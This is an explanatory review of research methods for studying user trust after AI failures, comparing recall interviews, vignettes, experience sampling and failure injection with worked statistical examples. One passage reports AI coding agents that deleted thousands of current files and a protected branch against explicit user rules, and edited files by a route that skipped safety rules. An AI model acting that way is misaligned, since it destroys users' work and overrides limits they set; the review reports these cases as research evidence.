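# Recall, hypothetical scenarios and in-the-moment observation in studies of trust after AI failures

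## How studies measure trust after an AI failure

Research on trust after AI failures examines how people's confidence in an AI system and their use of it change when the system gets something wrong. The subject belongs mostly to human-computer interaction and borrows from older psychology research on trust between people. Designers want to know which failures drive users away so that they can fix those first. Another concern is that people who still trust a system after repeated failures will act on its mistakes.

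AI failures are hard to study because they happen unpredictably in everyday settings, and many last only seconds. Most researchers therefore ask people to remember past failures or imagine new ones. Some collect reports in daily life, close to the event, and others cause the failures themselves. These methods can lead to different findings about the same failure.

An AI system fails when it does not do what its user wanted or expected, whether or not the user notices. By this definition, a system can pass its developer's tests and still fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts it as a failure when an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) departs from the user's expectations for the task.

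Trust is a user's attitude that a system will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting an output or delegating a task again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and explain how attitude and behaviour can differ. Someone may have a low opinion of a system but have to use it, or may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without checking its advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because they found it socially easier to approach. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer from a drop in ratings after a failure that people will stop using the system, or from continued use that they have forgiven it.

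### One failure, four measurements

Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected failures from users for *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*. In one ordinary case, a person alone at home tells a voice assistant to set a timer for ten minutes, and nothing happens. Suppose she is cooking, notices the silence after a minute and sets the timer by hand.

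In retrospective recall, people report past events or feelings from memory. A researcher might meet a user a month after her assistant mishandled a timer and ask about a time when it made a mistake. The user has to remember the timer, count it as a mistake, and work out how she felt about the assistant that evening. Cued recall makes remembering easier. The researcher first gives her a definition or an example, such as an assistant that doesn't respond when called, and then asks whether this has ever happened to her.

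A vignette is a short written scenario to which participants respond as if it had happened. The researcher doesn't need the cook for this method, because other people can read a few lines about a timer that never started, imagine that their own assistant failed this way, and rate their trust in it.

Experience sampling uses repeated short questionnaires in daily life. Her phone might prompt her twenty minutes after the silence to say whether anything has gone wrong and how much she trusts the assistant now. She could also fill in a form each time the assistant doesn't respond (an event-contingent report), or write an entry that night as part of a diary study. The questions can be very plain. One diary item in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, is how much the participant trusted the chatbot during that chat.

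In failure injection, the researcher introduces failures of a chosen type at chosen times. For example, the assistant ignores a fixed share of a participant's requests, and the researcher compares her later ratings and requests with those of people whose assistant answered every time. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested 577 people using AI-made diagrams, with the error rate set at 10%, 30% or 50%, and found that people who saw more errors used the AI less.

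A paper could label all four results "trust after a missed request", but recall gives the cook's present opinion of a past feeling, and the vignette gives strangers' guesses about how they would feel. The questionnaire on her phone records her attitude while dinner is still on the stove, which also reflects whatever else the assistant did that day. Only injection isolates the failure's effect, and only for a failure that the researcher designed.

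### Four quantities that studies confuse

Such ratings depend on four separate things: how often a failure occurs, whether the user notices it, how much it lowers trust at the time, and what the user later remembers. Another entry in Baughan and colleagues' collection shows that a failure can occur before the user notices it or loses trust. A user at home asked when a nearby Taco Bell closed, heard that it was open until 1 a.m., drove there and learned that it had closed at 11:30 p.m. The user noticed the failure only after the drive, so a questionnaire answered before then would have shown no loss of trust. If the user had stayed at home, they would not have noticed the failure, lost trust because of it or had a failure to remember.

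Conversation logs don't always show whether a user noticed an AI failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model tagged 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user gave one, and the rest were mixed. The most common pattern among these failures is one they call the walkaway, in which the conversation stops. A user who spots a bad answer and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes it. Most of the conversations also had only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to complain. Where users wrote more than once, the share with no overt sign fell to 50%.

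Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about invisibility is less informative than the drop in failures, because each exchange ended with the model's answer and no user was there to react to it.

Sound recordings give a very different figure. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon's Alexa and a custom audio recorder into 15 homes of older adults for four weeks. They found 632 errors in 2,552 exchanges, about one in four, and judged that participants had recognised about 80% of the resulting breakdowns. Participants mostly showed this through what they did next, such as repeating or rewording the request. They reacted aloud to under 14% of the errors,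 so counting only those reactions would have greatly understated how often they noticed a problem.

People are unlikely to lose trust in an AI over a failure they don't notice, and they may keep relying on it just as much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not learn it, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. A researcher who saw only the 48% figure might conclude that failures don't reduce reliance, even though these participants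 had no means of finding out that the assistant was wrong.

People can also notice an AI's error without showing it in their behaviour. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts checked AI ratings that included planted errors. They marked 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings as wrong, but they rarely revised their own ratings. An expert who sees that the AI is mistaken has good reason to keep her own rating, so a count of revisions would miss much of what the experts noticed.

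A failure can be absent from a set of recollections because it seldom happens, because people miss it, because they notice it and then forget, or because they remember it but do not think it worth telling. Researchers cannot tell which from the recollections alone.

### Baughan and colleagues' study of voice assistants

Baughan and colleagues combined free recall, cued recall and vignettes in a single project to find out which voice assistant failures damage trust most. They studied Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in the early 2020s, when people used them mainly for music, timers and shopping lists. The technology has since changed. Bhatia (2026), in *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*, reported that Apple was using Gemini-powered models for its next-generation Siri, and Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, described the new version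 as a natural part of an everyday routine. The study's failure rates and trust scores apply to the older products, but the methodological problem it ran into does not depend on them.

In the first part, Baughan and colleagues interviewed 12 people for about half an hour each. All used a voice assistant at least weekly, and eight used one every day. Applicants had to describe a failure they had experienced in one to three sentences, and the researchers chose participants partly by how detailed these descriptions were. The interviewers asked each person about a time when the assistant had made a mistake, the circumstances, how they felt, and what they did afterwards.

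At the same time, the team collected failures from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used a list of 12 failure sources, adapted from earlier work on language software and grouped by the stage at which things go wrong: getting the assistant's attention, capturing the speech, understanding it, and responding. Each worker answered questions about three randomly chosen sources, with every source shown equally often across workers. Workers who could recall such a failure described what they had said, how the assistant reacted, what the surroundings were, and how often this happened. They could also add one other failure. After cleaning, the dataset had 199 failures from 107 workers. The researchers reclassified failures that workers had assigned to the wrong source. Their two coders reached 70% agreement in the final round on a sample of 101,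 which suggests that some sources are hard to tell apart.

For the third part, 268 other Mechanical Turk workers read 12 scenarios, one for each source, drawn from a pool of five dataset entries per source. They had to imagine that an assistant they had used before had made the mistake, and to treat each scenario independently. They then gave three confidence ratings from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. *Ability* was confidence that the assistant is "generally capable of accurately responding to commands". *Benevolence* was confidence that its makers had designed it to satisfy its users' commands. *Integrity* was confidence that the assistant would not cause harm.

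The table gives the results for ability and benevolence, from the lowest ability rating to the highest.

| Failure source | What the assistant does | Ability: mean | Ability: coefficient | Benevolence: mean | Benevolence: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcapture | Takes in more than the request, often by listening on after it ends | 38.5 | −0.13 | 47.0 | −0.193 |
| Missed trigger | Does not respond when called | 41.2 | −0.10 | 47.1 | −0.228 |
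| Transcription | Mishears words | 42.3 | −0.06 | 51.0 | −0.101 |
| Misunderstanding | Hears correctly, picks the wrong action | 42.4 | −0.017 | 52.9 | −0.023 |
| No action | Hears the request, then gives up silently | 43.2 | −0.003 | 50.7 | −0.09 |
| Incorrect action | Gives wrong information | 44.0 | reference | 54.3 | reference |
| No understanding | Finds no action that fits the request | 45.3 | 0.06 | 52.5 | −0.043 |
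| Truncation | Cuts the user off | 48.7 | 0.16 | 58.1 | 0.126 |
| Noisy channel | Loses the request in background noise | 49.2 | 0.14 | 57.9 | 0.076 |
| Delayed trigger | Wakes too late to be useful | 49.3 | 0.16 | 55.6 | 0.043 |
| Spurious trigger | Wakes when nobody called | 57.9 | 0.36 | 64.2 | 0.236 |
| Ambiguity | Picks a reasonable but unintended meaning | 62.6 | 0.46 | 67.9 | 0.302 |

The coefficients come from regression models with the following outline:

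log(rating) = constant + effect of failure source + effect of general trust in people + effect of the individual respondent + error

Each coefficient compares a source with incorrect action. For overcapture the ability coefficient is −0.13, which on natural logarithms means a rating about 12% lower, and the plain means of 38.5 and 44.0 agree with that. (In the running text of the paper, the coefficients printed for overcapture are those of missed triggers, −0.10 and −0.228. The regression table has the values given above.)

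Baughan and colleagues attribute the pattern to wasted time and blame. When an assistant keeps listening or never starts, the user would have been better off doing the task by hand. When a request is ambiguous, users tend to see how the confusion arose and blame themselves. In one such scenario, a user asked about a fighter called Johnny Walker, and the assistant gave the founding date of the whisky company.

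That is plausible, but the stories also differ in what was at stake. The Johnny Walker story is harmless and rather funny, while the Taco Bell scenario, which represents incorrect action, ends in a pointless drive. Each source is represented by five such stories, and the regression has a term for the respondent but none for the story, so some of the difference between 38.5 and 62.6 may reflect those stakes. The gap between overcapture and missed triggers is under three points, which is too small to support a ranking, and the models do not test it.

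No one rated an assistant that had made no mistake, so the scores compare failures with one another but don't measure how much any of them lowered trust. For example, an ability rating of 62.6 after an ambiguous request could be a drop of thirty points or no drop.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would trust the assistant with a next task. The averages were 3.29 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a coworker and 1.56 for transferring money, and people who rated the assistant's ability higher were more willing to trust it with each task. These ratings measure intended reliance, and the study's only evidence of actual behaviour is the interviewees' recollections. Interviewees seldom recalled giving up the assistant altogether. They dropped the task that had gone wrong, kept using the assistant for simple things such as music, and later tried the task again. One interviewee,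 whose assistant had come up with the wrong name, went back to tapping contacts by hand for a while, then tried the assistant again while walking to the car with keys in one hand. The retry would look like recovered trust in a usage log, but the interviewee described it as a test.

### The missing missed triggers

The three parts of the study gave different results for missed triggers, the kind of failure in the timer example. None of the 12 interviewees described one. The crowd workers, who had definitions in front of them, supplied 25, making missed triggers the second most common source of failure in the dataset, after misunderstanding (38) and just ahead of noisy channel (22). Survey respondents rated missed triggers among the most damaging failures, with the second-lowest score for ability and nearly tied with overcapture for the lowest benevolence score.

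Forgetting is the obvious explanation for why none of the 12 interviewees mentioned a missed trigger, since the assistant stays silent and the user just repeats the request, but there are other possible reasons. The sample was small: if one user in ten would mention a missed trigger unprompted, a set of 12 interviews would still contain no mention about 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). Selecting people who could describe a failure in detail may have made a mention even less likely, because their failures probably had more detail to describe. Someone asked about a *mistake* may also not think of a time when the assistant did nothing.

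The transcripts even contain a trace of the missing failure. One interviewee, complaining that the assistant activated without being called, added that it was slower when she or he did call it, and said, "you could answer me when I'm talking to you". Baughan and colleagues coded the passage as a spurious trigger. The interviewee seems to have remembered slow or absent answers but didn't describe a specific incident, and the researchers counted incidents.

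The 25 entries do not measure how often assistants miss a trigger. Each worker was asked about three sources, so if all sources were shown equally often, about 27 of the 107 workers would have been asked about missed triggers. That is close to one entry per worker asked, although re-sorting and optional extra entries make the comparison approximate. The number suggests that nearly anyone can produce an example when prompted. The workers' own frequency ratings for missed triggers are consistent with this, averaging no higher than "sometimes".

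The low trust ratings have yet another cause. A respondent who reads that the assistant failed to answer is bound to notice the failure, while someone in a kitchen may put the same silence down to a mumbled word or a phone left in the next room. The ratings could therefore accurately reflect how people feel when they notice a missed trigger and still overstate how much missed triggers reduce trust over a month of ordinary use.

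Recording people as they use an AI can still leave gaps in the evidence. The device that Mahmood and colleagues built starts recording when Alexa's light comes on, so it would have missed any call that did not turn on the light, unless it was still recording an earlier exchange. It caught 69 requests that Alexa did not take in, and participants reacted aloud to only about 4% of them.

Baughan and colleagues warn that their interviews and dataset are subject to recall bias, meaning systematic error in what people remember or how they remember it. As an example, they note that missed and delayed triggers did not come up in the interviews. They add that the survey used hypothetical scenarios, that their participants were frequent users who probably forgive errors more easily than other people, and that the results may not apply to text-based or embodied agents. For future work, they propose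 using the dataset to introduce failures systematically and measuring the effect on trust through experience sampling or a diary study.

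## The case for asking people what they remember or imagine

Asking people what they remember captures some failures that other methods would almost certainly miss, although Baughan and colleagues' interviewees did not mention silent voice assistants. Suppose one user in twenty loses important work to an AI system in a given year. In a two-week study of 100 users, the expected number of such losses would be about 0.2 (100 × 1/20 × 2/52), so researchers would most likely record none. If they asked the same 100 people about the past year, about five would have a loss to report. Questionnaires sent at random moments would be even less likely to record a loss, because one of them would also have to arrive near the event. In *Assessing Users’ Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, Cobb and Gross repeat earlier psychologists' warning that random sampling is unlikely to catch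 rare experiences such as intense fear.

Such failures do happen. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from complaints about three AI coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. One user told an agent to pick out only old files and show them before deleting anything, but it deleted thousands of current notes. Another wrote rules against deleting branches (separate lines of work in a project), checked that all 14 rules were active, and then saw the agent delete a branch twice. In 16 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage was done. Yan chose well-documented cases, so 16 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often users notice too late.

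Users' accounts also contain information that logs lack, such as what the user wanted or expected. In 17 of Yan's episodes, a safeguard existed and worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered. One person kept safety rules in a project folder without knowing that they loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups. Nothing had technically malfunctioned, so a researcher would need the user's account to recognise this as a failure. An interviewer can also ask whom the user blamed and which tasks they have since stopped delegating.

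### The critical incident technique

John Flanagan, an American psychologist, developed a systematic way to collect such accounts during the Second World War, when the air force wanted to know what made pilots effective. His team asked pilots to recall an occasion when they became disoriented in combat and to describe what they saw, heard or felt just before. He later gave the method its standard form in *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954). Woolsey (1986) explains its two principles in *The Critical Incident Technique*, a guide for counselling researchers. Researchers ask for facts about behaviour instead of general impressions, and they keep only events that made a significant difference to the outcome.

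A study of this kind has five steps. The researcher first states the aim of the activity in everyday words, because participants will use that statement to decide which incidents to report. For AI agents, the aim might be "getting a task done without having to redo it". Woolsey, who was studying friendship, found this step one of the hardest. "Social support" proved too vague, so she asked for events that had strengthened the bond between two friends.

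The researcher then decides who will report, which situations they will report on, what period to cover, and how large an effect an event must have had to count. A study of AI agents might accept any failure in the past six months that made the user redo work, lose money or stop delegating a task. Flanagan preferred recent events that the participant had observed directly. Woolsey first planned to accept only events from the past year, but in her pilot interviews many of the important events were older and people still described them in detail, so she relaxed the limit.

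Most researchers collect the incidents by interview. The interviewer asks for one specific occasion, checks that it meets the criteria, finds out what led up to it and what followed, and asks for another. The wording of the question can matter. In Woolsey's pilot study, the phrase "your best friend" irritated some men because they had no single best friend, so she added "close friend" to the question.

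Sample size is counted in incidents, and Flanagan thought a study might need from 100 to 4,000. The researcher keeps a running count of new types and can stop when another hundred incidents add only two or three. Yan stopped before reaching that point because each case took so long to reconstruct. The last three batches of 30 GitHub issues added 4, 4 and 5 new families of technical fault.

In the fourth step, analysis, the researcher sorts the incidents into groups, often several times, and decides how broad the groups should be. Woolsey calls this the most difficult and frustrating step and accepts that it is subjective, although other people can sort the same incidents to see whether they arrive at similar groups. Finally, the researcher reports the range of incidents and what they have in common, but can't determine how common each type is because the participants chose which incidents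 to describe.

In a passage reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Critical Incidents* (2013), Flanagan argued that people identify extreme events more accurately than average ones. His argument supports asking people about serious failures, such as a deleted project, but gives little reason to ask about minor ones, such as a problem with a kitchen timer. He also took full and precise detail as a sign that an account is accurate, but precise accounts can be wrong, so it helps to check them against other evidence. Yan recorded whether each explanation rested only on the user's word or whether someone had reproduced the fault, found it in the source code or got the developers to confirm it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) applied a broader check, comparing the failures that concerned software developers with all 874 entries then in the AI Incident Database,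 a public collection of harms and near-harms.

### Memory as a guide to later choices

Even an inaccurate memory can be worth measuring if people act on it. The best-known evidence comes from *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003), which followed 41 American students, of 46 who started, before, during and after their spring break. The students predicted how much they would enjoy the trip and which emotions they would feel. During the break, which lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day to answer the same questions about the present moment. They answered again from memory a few days after returning and about four weeks after the break. About a week later, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same vacation again.

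The students remembered both more enjoyment and more negative emotion than they had reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much each measure contributes directly when the others are held constant. In separate analyses of overall enjoyment, positive emotion and negative emotion, only the remembered experience directly predicted the wish to repeat the trip. Students who had been happier during the break had a stronger wish to go again, but their momentary ratings added nothing significant once the model included what they remembered. This result is more surprising because the momentary ratings were averages of dozens of answers and therefore statistically more reliable.

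The result is less decisive than it sounds. With only 41 students, a nonsignificant path could still be real. The students gave their memory ratings about a week before the final question, but their momentary ratings more than a month before it. The memory ratings and the stated wish were both summary judgements of the whole trip, which would also bring them closer together. Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge that no one had to book anything, but they cite an earlier experiment with a more immediate decision, in which people held a hand in ice water and then chose which trial to repeat. Participants preferred the trial they remembered as less painful, even when their ratings during the trials favoured the other.

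In *Memory underpinnings of future intentions*, Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues (2017) tested what kind of memory matters for future intentions. In their first study, 120 students watched 28 minutes of a Lebanese film. A week later, they rated the film as a whole, listed the scenes they could recall and rated each one. The overall rating predicted whether they wanted to see the rest of the film or a sequel, and the ratings of individual scenes were not needed. In a second study, the question was about films related to only part of the original, such as one centred on a minor character. Memories of the relevant scenes were essential to predicting interest in these films. Students in the first study still recalled the film well after a week, listing 8.3 scenes on average, and more than 95% of their descriptions were accurate and specific.

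Researchers should therefore choose a memory question based on the decision they want to predict. Renewing a subscription to an AI assistant resembles watching the sequel, so a user's overall recalled trust may be enough to predict it. Letting an agent delete files again is more like choosing the film about the minor character, so the memory of one bad deletion should matter more. Baughan and colleagues' interviewees fit this pattern, since they mostly stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong but kept using it for others.

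Much everyday reliance on AI involves quick, repeated decisions, unlike choosing a holiday. A programmer may accept fifty suggestions in a day, each within seconds and with the code in front of her, and what she sees on the screen may matter more than what she remembers from last month. Her employer may also have chosen the tool. The argument from memory is strongest for occasional, deliberate choices, such as whether to keep paying for a product or trust it with a new kind of task. Even then, it extrapolates from the evidence, since Wirtz and Stragà studied holidays and films and measured only intentions.

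### How to improve recall

Researchers can make recall more accurate by asking about a short period with a clear starting point. "Since our interview on Monday" is better than "recently", because participants are less likely to count older failures. But a short period misses most of the rare events that are the main reason to use recall. If a failure happens to each user once a year, only about one user in 52 will have experienced it in the past week. Researchers may therefore want to ask about the past week for common failures and the past year for serious ones.

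Cues help people search their memories. Mittal and colleagues showed users of AI agents a definition and a short scenario for each type of failure, then asked those who had experienced it to describe the most recent occasion. Asking for the most recent occasion makes people less likely to choose their best story. Woolsey and a colleague gave participants the interview questions several days in advance so that they had time to think.

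Many AI systems also keep a record of past conversations, which gives participants a memory cue that Flanagan's pilots did not have. The participant and interviewer can scroll through the record together and stop wherever something went wrong. The log shows the date and exact words, and the participant can explain what they wanted, whether they noticed the failure and what they did after closing the window. Knowing what they did next could help explain the walkaways in Potts and Sudhof's conversations. The interviewer has to ask separately what the participant noticed at the time and what they notice now, because rereading can reveal errors they originally missed. This review will still miss any failures that the log did not record.

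The day reconstruction method is a more structured aid to memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues devised it as a less burdensome alternative to experience sampling. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, typically lasting between 15 minutes and two hours, and give each a short name such as "commuting to work". They then describe what they were doing and how they felt in each episode, before answering questions about the day as a whole. For research on AI failures, researchers could also ask whether the participant used an AI system during each episode, whether it did anything they did not want or expect, and how much they trusted it afterwards.

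Several researchers have compared the method with experience sampling, and Cobb and Gross summarise their results. Dockray and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar patterns of mood among women at work and on days off. Bylsma and colleagues, who studied people with and without depression, also reported close agreement. Han and colleagues studied corporate employees and found that mood and creativity were related in much the same way with both methods.

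Other comparisons were less favourable. Kim and colleagues found similar averages, but day reconstruction missed detailed changes in mood and fatigue and was inaccurate about when things happened. Lucas and colleagues concluded from two studies that, for many common purposes, researchers cannot safely assume that the methods give the same information. Even Dockray and colleagues found closer agreement for averages over the whole period than for individual moments.

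These results are compatible if people remember roughly how yesterday went but forget smaller changes during the day. Day reconstruction would then suit a study of whether people trust an assistant less on days when it fails, but would be poorly suited to finding out whether trust recovers within ten minutes. The comparisons covered mood, fatigue and creativity, so their relevance to trust in AI is an inference.

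Cobb and Gross also ran their own comparison, in which 17 people recorded one day's episodes after random prompts, at the end of each episode, or on the following day. Episodes averaged 80 minutes in the prompted group, 97 minutes in the group that reported each episode as it ended, and 110 minutes in the group that reconstructed the day afterward. Cobb and Gross suggest that reconstruction makes timing less accurate. Another explanation is that the prompted group had to list everything since the last prompt, about every 90 minutes, which would tend to break long episodes into shorter ones. The reported p-value of 0.029 also matches a test that treats all 157 episodes as independent, although they came from only 17 people. Because all three groups answered the questions about their experiences the next day, the study can't show how remembered feelings differ from momentary ones.

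### What vignettes can separate

Recall limits researchers to the failures that people happen to have had. Someone who lost a week's work to an agent probably uses AI differently from someone whose assistant misheard a song title, so a difference in their trust might have little to do with the failures. A vignette study avoids this problem by assigning failures at random. Everyone in a group reads about the same failure, and nobody can overlook it.

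Vignettes also let the researcher change one feature of a task, such as its stakes, and keep everything else the same. In real tasks, several features tend to vary together. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for example, students gave a general-purpose AI agent five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and how easily someone could undo the result. If students are less willing to let an agent send an email than summarise a document, any of these differences could be the reason.

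Hypothetical scenarios are also safer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Some of the recommendations were wrong, which would be unacceptable with real patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used vignettes about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. An experiment on bail in real courts would interfere with decisions about people's freedom.

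A small example shows how such a study works. Participants read one version of this text:

*You ask the AI assistant on your phone to remind you at 6 p.m. to [watch a television programme / take your heart tablet]. [The reminder comes at 7 p.m. / No reminder comes, and you notice this at 7 p.m.]*

The four versions combine two types of failure with two levels of stakes, and the user loses an hour in each. Each participant rates their trust in the assistant from 0 to 100. The averages in this table are invented.

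| Stakes | Late reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Low: television programme | 70 | 60 |
| High: heart tablet | 55 | 35 |

A design that includes every combination is called factorial, and this one can estimate three effects:

- **Effect of failure type.** Having no reminder costs 10 points more than a late one when the stakes are low (60 − 70) and 20 points more when they are high (35 − 55). The average, or main effect, is −15.
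- **Effect of stakes.** High stakes cost 15 points with a late reminder (55 − 70) and 25 with none (35 − 60), so the main effect is −20.
- **Interaction.** The difference between the failure types is 10 points larger when the stakes are high (−20 − (−10) = −10). An interaction of zero would mean that failure type mattered equally at both levels.

A regression gives the same information:

rating = 70 − 10 × (no reminder) − 15 × (high stakes) − 10 × (no reminder and high stakes) + error

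Each term in brackets equals 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of −10 for no reminder therefore applies only to the low-stakes version and is not the main effect, which is −15. Readers of published tables can easily confuse the two.

The design is efficient because every participant contributes to both main effects. If 100 people read each version and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of each main effect is 2 points (20/√100). The standard error of the interaction is 4 points, so estimating it as precisely would take four times as many people.

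The assistant fails in every version, as in Baughan and colleagues' survey, so measuring how much either failure lowers trust would require a fifth group whose reminder arrives at 6 p.m. The example also has only one story for each level of stakes, and people may feel differently about television and heart tablets for reasons unrelated to stakes. Using several stories per level would reduce this problem.

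The order and layout of the answers can also bias the results. In *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 102 students chose between an AI and a human adviser in 30 scenarios, using a slider with the AI always on the left. A habit of moving the slider to one side would have looked like a preference for the adviser on that side. This habit would not explain why the students favoured AI for factual questions and people for social ones, but it could have shifted both results.

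Each two-level feature added to a scenario doubles the number of versions. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, varied five features, including the stakes and whether the adviser was an AI or a human, which required 32 versions. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) used a carefully chosen 8 of the 16 combinations of four features. Such a design can still separate main effects from interactions between two features, but it cannot tell some of those interactions apart.

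### A current example

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-by-two design. In the second of its two experiments, 570 people in Germany imagined themselves as the patient in four eye consultations. The AI either highlighted features in the retinal images or also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor looked at the AI's output either together with the images or only after forming an opinion. A fifth group, added for comparison, read about a doctor who used no AI. Participants rated their trust in the medical decisions from 1 to 7.

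When the doctor looked at everything together, estimated average trust was 5.51 if the AI only highlighted features and 4.87 if it also suggested a diagnosis. When the doctor formed an opinion first, the estimates were 5.54 and 5.36. Estimated trust was therefore 0.64 points lower with the AI's diagnosis in the first case and 0.18 points lower in the second, though the 0.18-point difference was not statistically significant. A study that varied only what the AI did could not have shown how much it matters whether the doctor forms an opinion first.

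Vignettes can also show that trust and intended reliance don't always change together. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust was lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features (5.00 versus 5.37). The difference in willingness to follow the doctor's advice was smaller (5.42 versus 5.62) and not significant.

Schaffernak and colleagues wrote the scenarios with help from eye doctors and tested an early version on 380 people. Each participant read about the same kind of AI support in all four consultations, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess. In the second experiment, 189 of the 850 participants failed a check on how the doctor had used AI. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, but the pattern was the same with them included. The participants were young, with an average age of 25, and many were part-time students,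 so older eye patients might have answered differently.

The scenarios did not say whether the AI was right, so they measure trust in a way of using AI, not trust after a failure. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) did describe failures. In one scenario, an assistant on a comparison website had previously helped the participant choose a phone plan. Some participants read that the plan had turned out to have poor reception and too little data, and others read that they had been happy with it. Average trust was 3.38 out of 7 after the bad plan and 5.03 after the good one. This 1.65-point gap combines the harm from a bad experience with the benefit of a good one. Separating the two would require a group that read about no earlier experience.

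In a second experiment with different participants, McGrath and colleagues described an assistant that had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so. That user paid more than necessary, while the user in the first experiment had poor reception for six months. Because the losses differed, comparing the two experiments would not show whether people lose more trust over incompetence or over hidden sponsorship. Researchers could test this by pairing each kind of failure with the same small and large losses and assigning participants at random to the four versions.

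## The case for recording failures as they happen

People who recall an AI failure, or read about one in a scenario, are describing a state of mind they are not in. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking users within minutes of a failure, when they still remember what they wanted and what the system did, and can report how much they trust it now. If researchers ask often enough, they also learn how much users trusted the system before the failure.

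Psychologists have used this method since at least the 1970s, when Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and colleagues studied how adolescents spend their time. In *The Experience of Trust in Everyday Life*, Weiss, Burgmer and Hofmann review later studies that applied it to trust between people, from close partners to strangers. Researchers studying trust in AI can use the method almost unchanged.

### Choosing when to ask

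On a fixed schedule, the questionnaire arrives at the same times each day, such as 8 p.m. Participants can plan around it, but if someone's AI assistant fails at breakfast, the failure is twelve hours old by the time she reports it. A random schedule can prompt her at any time. Random prompts sometimes bunch together, so many researchers make them semi-random, either by setting a minimum gap or by picking one random moment in each block of the day. *Examining the use of experience sampling methods in sport psychology research* gives the example of five two-hour blocks. Some teams do this to avoid days on which every prompt arrives in the morning, according to *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment in autism research* ("ecological momentary assessment" is health researchers' name for much the same method).

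In event-contingent reporting, no signal prompts participants, so they have to remember to report and know which events count. Wheeler and Reis, as cited by Cobb and Gross, recommend this schedule only when researchers can define the event clearly and are interested in one or a few kinds of activity. AI failures meet the second condition better than the first, so participants need a definition with examples and a rule for counting repeated attempts. Otherwise, if an assistant gets the same request wrong three times in a row, one participant may report one failure and another may report three.

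Researchers can also combine schedules. *Intensive Longitudinal Methods Among Adults With Breast or Lung Cancer* covers 41 studies, six of which added event-contingent reports to another schedule. Four of these asked patients to report adverse events when they occurred, which is close to what researchers would need to study AI failures. Another sent a prompt when a sensor detected that the patient's stress had passed a threshold. A study of AI could similarly use software that sends a question when a user repeats a request.

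How often to ask depends on how fast the answer changes. Courtney and Dunton (2026), in *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research*, recommend a daily diary for things that vary from day to day and several questionnaires a day for things that vary over hours. When nobody knows the timescale, they advise starting with the more frequent questionnaires, because researchers can average hourly answers into daily ones but can't split a daily answer into hourly ones. That advice applies after an AI failure, when trust might recover with the next good answer or stay low for a week.

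The reporting schedule can affect what people report as well as how many reports they make. Cobb and Gross summarise three studies that compared prompts with event-contingent reports. Himmelstein and colleagues, who studied social interactions, received more reports from the event-contingent group but judged that researchers could use either method to estimate averages and associations. Dawood and colleagues had psychotherapy outpatients use both methods at the same time, and found more pleasant and more intense feelings in the event-contingent reports. Wouters and colleagues, who studied snacking, found that the two methods gave similar figures for the energy in a single snack but different figures for how much people ate in a day.

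Cobb and Gross's own comparison of 17 people was largely inconclusive. The six people who received random prompts listed 10.8 episodes on average, the five who reported each episode as it ended listed 8.2, and the six who reconstructed the day afterwards listed 8.5. These differences were not statistically significant. One person in the prompted group listed 20 episodes; without them, the group's average would have been 9.0.

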